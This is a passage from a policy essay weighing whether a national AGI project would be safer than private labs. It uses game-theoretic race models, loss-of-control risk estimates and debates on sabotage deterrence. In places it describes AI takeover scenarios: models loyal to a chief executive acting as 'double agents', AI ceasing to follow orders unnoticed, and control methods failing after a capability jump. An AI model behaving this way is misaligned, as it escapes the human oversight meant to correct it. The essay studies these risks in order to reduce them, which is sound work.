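A company could also become too powerful to restrain. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading American labs are only a few months apart, and that a lead this small, which makes little difference today, could become an enormous lead in ability if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The police and the armed forces would then depend on one supplier for protection, including protection from that supplier's own AI. If its models put the chief executive's orders first, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

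Cotra discusses rules for companies and doesn't propose a government takeover. Keeping several companies level would help balance their power but leave each less time for safety. She is more interested in two other rules. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. Outsiders would check that they complied.

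A national project could follow some of the same rules. It could train its AI to obey the law rather than the president, which might be the most important safeguard. But a project that exists to stay ahead of China could hardly sell its best model to anyone who wanted it. It might instead give access to Congress, the courts and an independent inspector, though each would need enough computing power and expertise to use it.

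Amodei puts AI companies below states on his list, partly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal. A company trying to take over would also have to overcome an army, which a president trying to stay in power would already command. On the other hand, voters can remove a president, at least until a coup succeeds, but have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Cotra's argument is therefore a strong reason to supervise a leading company, but a weaker reason to merge it with the state, because merging them would combine the company's AI with the government's army.

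Allies could provide another check. Aschenbrenner suggests something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. An American president who needed Britain's permission would be less free to misuse the project. But the Quebec Agreement lasted only as long as it suited the United States. Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and by 1948 Britain had given up its right of consent.

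A democratic government would be a safer owner than a company only if these restraints were in place before the AI was powerful enough to overcome them. That is difficult for anyone who wants a project quickly, because passing laws, training independent inspectors and giving other institutions their own systems would all take time. An official who believed that China was seven months behind could always argue for doing these things later.

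A coup would also make it easier to lose control of the AI. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to keep it in check. They would have removed the officials and soldiers who might have stopped them, and who might also have noticed that the AI was no longer following orders.

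## Does it matter who owns a system that nobody controls?

Courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders restrain the people who command an AI, but they do nothing to restrain an AI that has stopped taking commands. This is the main objection to the idea that AGI would be safe in a democracy's hands. Ownership determines whose orders a system should follow, so it no longer matters who owns the system after a loss of control, when it follows nobody's orders.

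This is why Max Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race and not an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in the race he describes in *The Hopium Wars*, there is nothing to gain by building AGI first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, go further in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, so having good operators doesn't help: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They rate today's AI engineers below the staff of Chernobyl, who had a reactor that physicists understood and safety manuals, even though they neglected the manuals.

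The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* says its author would "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if Dr. Evil used superintelligent AI, because it would mean that somebody had managed to control the AI.

These writers differ in how confident they are. In 2024 Tegmark considered it "highly unlikely" that anyone would learn to control AGI in time if companies simply kept scaling up, but he allowed that they might succeed later. He has since put the danger at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that Soares gives "at least 95%" for extinction on the current path. Yudkowsky told the New York Times reporter who profiled him in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. *Bentham's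 Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defense of the book, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers only to accept that the title is true, not to accept a particular probability, but a government deciding what to do still needs to know how likely the title is to be true.

The argument weakens as the risk falls. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble. They think those odds are wildly wrong. But the median expert estimate in recent surveys is much closer to 5% than to 95%, so the argument should also be tested at lower risks.

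### A small model

Suppose a democratic state must decide whether to build AGI. Its choice depends on four numbers:

- p is the chance that it loses control if it builds.
- q is the chance that the rival builds if the democracy does not.
- r is the chance that the rival loses control if it builds.
- v is the value of a world in which the rival controls AGI.

On this scale, loss of control is worth 0. A democracy that keeps control of its AGI is worth 1, and so is a world in which nobody builds it. The two choices are then worth:

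building = 1 − p

holding back = (1 − q) + q(1 − r)v

The second line adds up the ways holding back could turn out well. Either nobody builds, which is worth 1, or the rival builds and keeps control, which is worth v. If the rival builds and loses control, everyone gets 0.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. They count a Chinese victory as equal to a loss of control, so v is 0 and r makes no difference. Building is worth 0.90 and holding back 0.80, so the United States builds. This is a prediction, not a recommendation, about a state that cares above all about its own survival and for which nothing could be worse than being at an enemy's mercy. They say that from humanity's point of view, human survival matters more than American security.

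If a Chinese victory is better than a loss of control, the answer may change. Suppose China is just as likely to lose control, so that r is also 0.10. Holding back is then worth 0.80 + 0.18v, which is better than building if v exceeds about 0.56. Building brings a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back brings a 2% chance of that and an 18% chance of a world under China's AGI. By building, the United States would add 8 percentage points to the risk of losing control in order to avoid the 18% chance of a Chinese victory. That is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory is more than 44% as bad as losing control.

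| Situation | p | q | r | Building | Holding back | Holding back wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example, with equal risks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.18v | v is above 0.56 |
| The rival is certain to build | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90v | v is above 1 |
| The same, but hurrying raises p | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90v | v is above 0.78 |
| Very high risk, and the rival might hold back | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.08v | v is 0 or more |

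The last row uses Tegmark's 90% for both sides. Holding back is the better choice even if a rival's victory is worth nothing, because the rival has a 20% chance of not building and the democracy has only a 10% chance of keeping control. The same is true whenever q is smaller than p. At Yudkowsky's 99.5%, a 1% chance that the rival would hold back is enough. A much lower risk is sufficient if the rival is unlikely to build. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction. The upper end of that range would remove the case for building in Katzke and Futerman's example.

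The suicide-race argument therefore depends on q as well as p. In Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark says he thinks q should be low, because no government, including China's, has an incentive to build an AGI that takes away its power. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies. This is reasonable, but q depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and they may build AGI if they think the risk is 5%, even if it is really 95%.

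### When the rival is certain to build

In the second row of the table, the rival will build AGI whether or not the democracy does, and both have the same chance of losing control. Building is then better for any v below 1. It doesn't reduce the 10% risk, but it decides who is in charge in the other 90% of cases.

This result holds even at Yudkowsky's odds. If both sides had a 99.5% chance of losing control, building would be worth 0.005 and holding back 0.005v, so building would still be better, by at most 0.005. The near-certainty of losing control therefore doesn't by itself refute the case for going first. But it makes the gain from going first tiny, and any chance of persuading the rival to stop far more valuable than that gain.

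Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives much the same result from a model of two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, provided there is no catastrophe, and nothing to the other. Deploying uses up 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. A state can expect to lose 130 if it deploys first and 200 if its rival does, so deploying first is better by 70. The difference is still 70 if each state would lose a million in the catastrophe, because both suffer it whoever causes it. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

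Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to avoid the war, so it has a stronger reason to wait when the war would be more destructive. In his AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a state. But Tan assumes this, since his states are already racing and each treats the other's acceleration as given. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait too, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out when a state compares racing with waiting.

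The comparison also assumes that the democracy and its rival run equal risks. In the third row of the table, the rival is still certain to build, but hurrying to beat it raises the democracy's own risk to 30%. Holding back is then the better choice if v is above about 0.78. A rival with nobody to beat might well build more carefully, because it could take its time.

The opposite is possible too. If the rival had a 30% chance of losing control and the democracy only 10%, the democracy would cut the risk by 20 percentage points by building first. This is the only version of "better us than them" that is an argument about safety. But both sides can believe they are the safer one, and they can't both be right. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap". A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival gains an extra incentive to go first, equal to the harm from the catastrophe times the difference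 in risk. The states that fear AGI most may therefore hurry most.

China would not necessarily be the more reckless. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a party preoccupied with keeping power has an unusually strong reason to stop an AI that might take it. It notes that China has refused advanced Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, and has publicized court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. These are weak signs of caution about control, since a government could want to protect its chip makers and workers without worrying about rogue AI. The essay also gives a good reason to expect China to be more reckless, which is that officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who warned the public would probably be punished.

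### Is lasting authoritarian rule nearly as bad as extinction?

A famous answer to this question comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. He and his colleagues had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

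In the model, Compton's v is close to 1. He would accept only a tiny risk of extinction to prevent a Nazi victory, and he supported the bomb test because he thought the risk was that small. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives his figure as slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by Tegmark and three of his students, gives it as less than three in 100,000, 90 times as high, and calls the story apocryphal. Katzke and Futerman's 10% is more than 3,000 times even the higher figure. Tegmark and his students call the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", and want companies to calculate it before they build superintelligence.

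People argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) objects that no policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, since policies only made each more or less likely. The same is true of AGI, so someone can think extinction is much worse than Chinese rule and still favor building. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building is still narrowly better with v at 0.5, where extinction is twice as great a loss as a Chinese victory.

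The case for a low v is that AI could make tyranny inescapable, as Aschenbrenner warns in *Situational Awareness*. If such a regime never ended, v would depend entirely on what life was like under it. A cruel enough regime could be worse than extinction, which would make v negative.

The case for a high v is that the survivors of a dictatorship might one day be free, whereas extinction is final. Suppose a regime has a 0.1% chance of falling each year, so it would last 1,000 years on average. Suppose also that life under it is worth nothing and that life after it is as good as if it had never existed. Then v is about 0.9 if humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it, but only about 0.37 if humanity has 1,000. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the distant recovery is worth nothing. So two people could agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether to build,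 because one gives more weight to the distant future.

Loss of control might not mean extinction either. If people survived but had no power over their future, the outcome might resemble living under a human dictator, and the gap between the two disasters would be smaller than Compton's remark suggests.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a different scale that may make the judgment easier. They set a safe victory at 1 and, in the harshest case, defeat by the rival at 0. Catastrophe costs C, which can be greater than 1. Converting this to the scale used above gives:

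v = C / (1 + C)

If catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it, C is 1 and v is 0.5. If it is nine times as far below, C is 9 and v is 0.9. The threshold of 0.56 in Katzke and Futerman's example corresponds to a C of only 1.25.

Roussel and colleagues use C to work out when two states would choose to pause. They assume that a state that races has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and that a state that pauses has none but is less likely to win. In their model, if the states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology, each prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.6, provided the other pauses too, and prefers to pause even if the other races once C exceeds about 8.9. Both therefore race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two, both racing and both pausing are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states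 trust each other. If one state is well ahead, it may also choose to pause while the one behind keeps racing.

A blogger at Bayesian Investor argues that even people who care mainly about democracy should worry less about which country gets superintelligence first. The blogger assumes that the AI fully obeys at least one person, so the argument concerns only v. If r is high enough, even a rival's worst intentions hardly matter, because the rival would not be in charge long enough to carry them out.

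### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that if the democracy builds, it finishes first. Suppose instead that its project provokes the rival into racing, and that the democracy has a 70% chance of winning. If a rival's victory is still worth nothing, the value of building in Katzke and Futerman's example falls from 0.90 to 0.63, below the 0.80 for holding back. Building is better only if the chance of winning is above 89%.

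Provoking a rival may be the more serious problem. The example assumes only a 20% chance that China would build AGI if the United States didn't, so an American project could be the main cause of the race it was meant to win. Tegmark thinks that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. A government could also make the opposite mistake by holding back in the hope that its rival will do the same, while the rival continues in secret.

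A rival might also start a war to stop the project. In the example, building leads by 0.10. An 11% chance of a war as bad as losing control would cancel that lead, and so would an 11% chance that a successful American project ended in a dictatorship as bad as the Chinese one.

Winning the race also doesn't necessarily stop the rival from building AGI later. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern challenges supporters of a race to say what they would do after winning it if China were only a year or two behind. If both countries eventually build AGI and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that both keep control is 81%. To reduce the added risk, the winner would have to prevent the second project or help make it safer. Even a single project might face the risk repeatedly, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes. If it built five new systems, each with an independent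 10% risk, the chance of keeping control throughout would be 59%.

Most of the factors the model omits favor holding back, but one important factor, the benefits of AGI, favors building. The model gives a world without AGI the same value as a world with AGI under control. Suppose a world without AGI is instead worth 0.90, because it lacks the cures and wealth AGI could have produced. Holding back in the example is then worth 0.72 + 0.18v, which exceeds 0.90 only if a rival's victory is better than a democratic one. A few years' delay would sacrifice much less than giving up AGI forever, so the size of this correction depends on how long the democracy would have to wait.

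The model also treats each state as one person with a clear view of the odds. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may choose a policy that helps it stay in office over one that is better for the country in the long run. An official might be much surer of the rival's plans than the evidence justifies.

### What ownership can change

The objection refutes the claim that AGI would be safe because a democracy owned it. If two projects use the same methods and take the same care, the chance of losing control is the same whoever owns them. But ownership could still matter, because a different owner may use different methods or take more or less care, which could change that chance.

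The owner can change p by spending more or less time on safety. Ownership can also change q, since a military project may alarm a rival more than a commercial project would, though only a government can negotiate a treaty. v also depends partly on policy. A rival that had agreed to limits on its AI, or whose neighbors could still defend themselves, would leave the rest of the world better off than a rival without those constraints.

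Small changes can reverse the decision. In Katzke and Futerman's example, with v at 0.5, building is worth 0.90 and holding back is worth 0.89. If putting the government in charge raised p from 10% to 12%, the United States would do better to hold back.

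## Would a national project slow the race or speed it up?

Developers who fear losing a race have less time to look for faults, so a government could change the chance of losing control of AGI by slowing the race or speeding it up. Merging the American labs into one national project would end the competition between them, but it might intensify the competition with China.

### How racing raises the risk

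*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's ability is set at random, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety level. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

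Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each team's ability is somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Winning would now carry a 10% risk of disaster, but the team's expected payoff still rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. They stop there because the added danger of a further cut would outweigh the gain in speed. Each team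 still has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

For any number of teams that don't know anyone's ability, the formula is:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (enmity × number of teams)

Here µ is the highest ability a team can have, and the risk is zero if the formula gives a negative number. When µ is large, skill matters much more than haste, so a team gains little by reducing safety. With µ = 2 in the example, neither team would reduce its safety at all. Teams that know more about their abilities behave differently, as the table shows for µ = 1.

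| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 44% | 66% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

The last three rows can represent a merger between two American labs that are racing one Chinese lab, with an enmity of 0.6 among all three. If the American labs merge and nothing else changes, the risk falls, with the largest drop (from 44% to 17%) when nobody knows anyone's ability. But if the merger alarms China and enmity rises to 0.9, the risk returns to roughly its original level.

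Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. The team running a secret national project would still know its own ability, so secrecy would not restore the safer condition in which no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

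When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an expected value of less than 0.3. If it stays behind, it expects exactly 0.3, because the leader has a 60% chance of success and the second team values that success at 0.5, so it has no reason to overtake. A national project that doubled the lead to 0.6 could be completely safe, but if it also doubled enmity, its safety level would still be 0.6.

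These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a sufficiently careful team could remove the risk entirely, and nobody knows whether that is true of AGI. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity toward every other, which probably makes a merger look better than it is. Two American companies would presumably mind each other's success much less than Washington and Beijing would, so merging the companies removes only the mildest rivalry in the race.

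### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examine the consequences of merging the AGI projects of the United States and its allies. They call it a rough research note, but the comparison is unusually careful.

A single project would have no Western competitors, which should reduce the pressure to neglect safety. This benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and a government could use regulation to slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Companies may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

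The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power in one project would probably help it reach AGI sooner. That might make the project safer, because a country with a longer lead has more time to stop later before its rival catches up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate American labs would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 31. If pooling cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would grow from 7 months to 13, and the project could work on safety for up to a year before China caught up.

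But China might merge its own labs in response. If that cut its time from 31 months to 25, the lead would be seven months again, and both countries would reach AGI six months earlier, with less time to learn how to control it. The American project might also lose speed to bureaucracy, or have fewer new ideas because fewer groups were trying different approaches. If that delayed it by three months, the lead would be down to four. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the project directly, for example by blockading Taiwan, and might try harder to steal the model.

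A longer lead also helps only if the project uses it to slow down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would have told voters for years that every month mattered, and might find it politically impossible to stop for six months at the most dangerous point. Separate companies could be equally unwilling to stop, but a president could order them to without abandoning a policy of racing.

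Whether a national project would speed up the race depends heavily on how much faster China could go. A country that is already racing as fast as it can has little room to respond, but China's public plans are mostly about spreading AI through its economy, so an American crash program could change its priorities. But Chinese labs are short of chips, and the government could not immediately get them more. If China can't keep up, merging the Western projects would lengthen the West's lead and reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which Hadshar and Davidson list as one way they could be wrong.

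They conclude that the effect on takeover risk is unclear, but their best guess is that centralization would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. A single project would make a coup easier. It would also have little reason to sell its best AI widely or cheaply, whereas companies with competitors share access because they would otherwise lose customers. Everyone outside the project would therefore have less access to a technology that could greatly improve their lives. The project's designers could require it to share access, but a later government could drop that requirement.

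Their view is tentative and depends partly on their estimate that the danger from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentration of power in return for even a modest reduction in that danger. They also admit that the government might be unable to regulate several companies well enough to stop them from racing, or to secure all of them against theft.

Forethought is more confident that the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and safety tests, then give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second arrangement gives a government much of the power to slow a domestic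 race without merging the companies.

Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that one project is inevitable, which Aschenbrenner uses to support his prediction of a government takeover. Training runs are becoming more expensive, but as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. They think the government will want to be heavily involved for national security reasons, but it could be involved through contracts and partnerships.

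### What the case for racing assumes

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. The assumptions, which they grant for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

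The most immediate danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to attack it while they still could. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited missile strike on data centers and chip factories, hoping the United States would not start a nuclear war in response.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without seriously risking a Chinese attack. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but China could probably detect it from the data centers, energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but this requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve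 the problem either, because preventing China from keeping pace by stealing the project's work would give it more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control, since control methods might stop working after the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires. The third is that the people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. A project that had to be fast and secret would also give the public or Congress little chance to decide how to restrain them.

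The United States would have to survive all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 51% chance of surviving all three. The 80% figure is hypothetical, since Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risks.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is powerful against people who are sure that superintelligence will be decisive. Someone who expects it to bring a large but manageable advantage has less reason to fear a war, but also less reason to start a crash program. The prediction of war is the part most open to doubt. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, even though it stood to lose its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear powers have fought a major war against each other. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind in AI regularly resorted to military conflict, but those players didn't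 risk real losses.

### Would each side hold back if the other did?

People who favor racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is really a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

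| What a state does | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table makes sense only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair. In the usual order, a state that held back would get 2 against a racing rival and a state that raced would get 1, so holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.)

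Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, because it pays nothing if the other state races. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if:

10p > p + 1, which means p > 1/9

So a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could survive even if compliance checks were imperfect.

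The one-in-nine threshold comes from illustrative payoffs, and it depends heavily on the payoff for a state that holds back and loses. That state gets 0, only one point less than if both had raced, which is reasonable if a race would probably end in disaster anyway. But suppose defeat is worth −50, because it means being at an enemy's mercy forever. The game is still a trust dilemma, but a state should then hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too.

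Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have reached both answers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries.

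The two games differ in what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's version, racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might still lose control of its AI, start a war or become a dictatorship. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would race regardless of what the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, work out exactly where one game turns into the other. Two states choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. Accelerating also imposes an expected cost c on both states, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.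 The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a state gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

| What the two states do | Payoff to a state if c is 10 | Payoff to a state if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It develops steadily while the other accelerates | 26 | −4 |
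| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

If the shared danger, c, is 10, a state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. If c is 40, it prefers steady development when its rival does the same, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to. The level of trust it needs to choose steady development is the gain from accelerating divided by c, which here is 24/40, or 60%. Katzke and Futerman's one in nine therefore corresponds to a shared danger nine times as large as the gain from accelerating. The median expert's estimates of catastrophe are high enough to worry about, but they don't show that the danger is close to nine times the gain.

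A national project could change both sides of this comparison. When companies sell AI around the world, the country in second place still gets many of the benefits. A military project that kept its best systems to itself would give that country much less. If B fell from 20 to 0, the gain from accelerating would rise from 24 to 30. With c at 25, that alone would turn a game in which both states could hold back into one in which neither would. Governments might avoid this by promising to share the benefits, though a rival would have to believe the promise.

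Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating state is enough to create the full danger, so a second state adds none by accelerating too. Tan's "suicide region" depends on the same assumption. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, a state has more reason to hold back, even when its rival doesn't.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both states earn something from AI in the meantime. In the version where each state sticks to one speed, and with c at 10, steady development is stable only if it earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating would when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 14 more when the chance is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far away. Each state can also deter the other from cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently, but only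 if it can detect cheating.

### Would a rival sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state made an open bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage it without waiting to find out whether they could trust it. They would perhaps start by hacking its training runs and eventually attack its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and want governments to make it more stable. The risk of sabotage is one reason they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI.

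A project on this scale would be hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading data centers hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They want states to agree on which activities would provoke sabotage, respond in gradual steps and let each other inspect their facilities. They mainly want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They also consider such research a plausible way for a state to lose control, so deterring it would reduce that risk as well as the risk of one state dominating the others.

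In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues doubt that two rival countries could deter each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI facilities on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even a credible threat might not change the target's behavior. A government that gave up its project would lose roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue.

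Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a moment nobody can clearly identify. He and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that rules for sabotage would make them more manageable. Even a government that refused to stop would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow it down. They also don't think deterrence requires an exact red line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

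This answers the demand for exact red lines well, but does little to help states see whether a rival has reached one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, because even with the company's help and internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge whether AI was helping Anthropic's researchers or had replaced them, and a mistake could start a war.

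The likelihood of sabotage also depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to affect some fields much sooner than others, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make themselves harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends preparing to withstand the dangers on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. If withstanding those dangers matters more than being ahead, a crash program to finish first is also less useful.

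In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

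The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of those conflicts would become nuclear wars, but the possibility is a large risk to weigh against any safety gained from a longer lead. China might attack private data centers for the same reasons, so leaving the work to companies would not remove the danger. But China would find it much easier to believe the worst about a state project with the declared aim of military dominance, and putting the work in one place would make a single attack more effective.

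Trying to prevent sabotage can make the project look more threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI programs so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't need to use missiles. Yet Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge largely because he thinks it could keep Chinese spies out.

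## Would a government run the work more safely than companies do?

The best-known reason for putting a government in charge is to keep Chinese spies out, but that mainly helps prevent theft. To make a loss of control less likely, a government would also have to be better than a company at finding faults in its AI and at stopping work when it found them.

### What companies and governments want from AI

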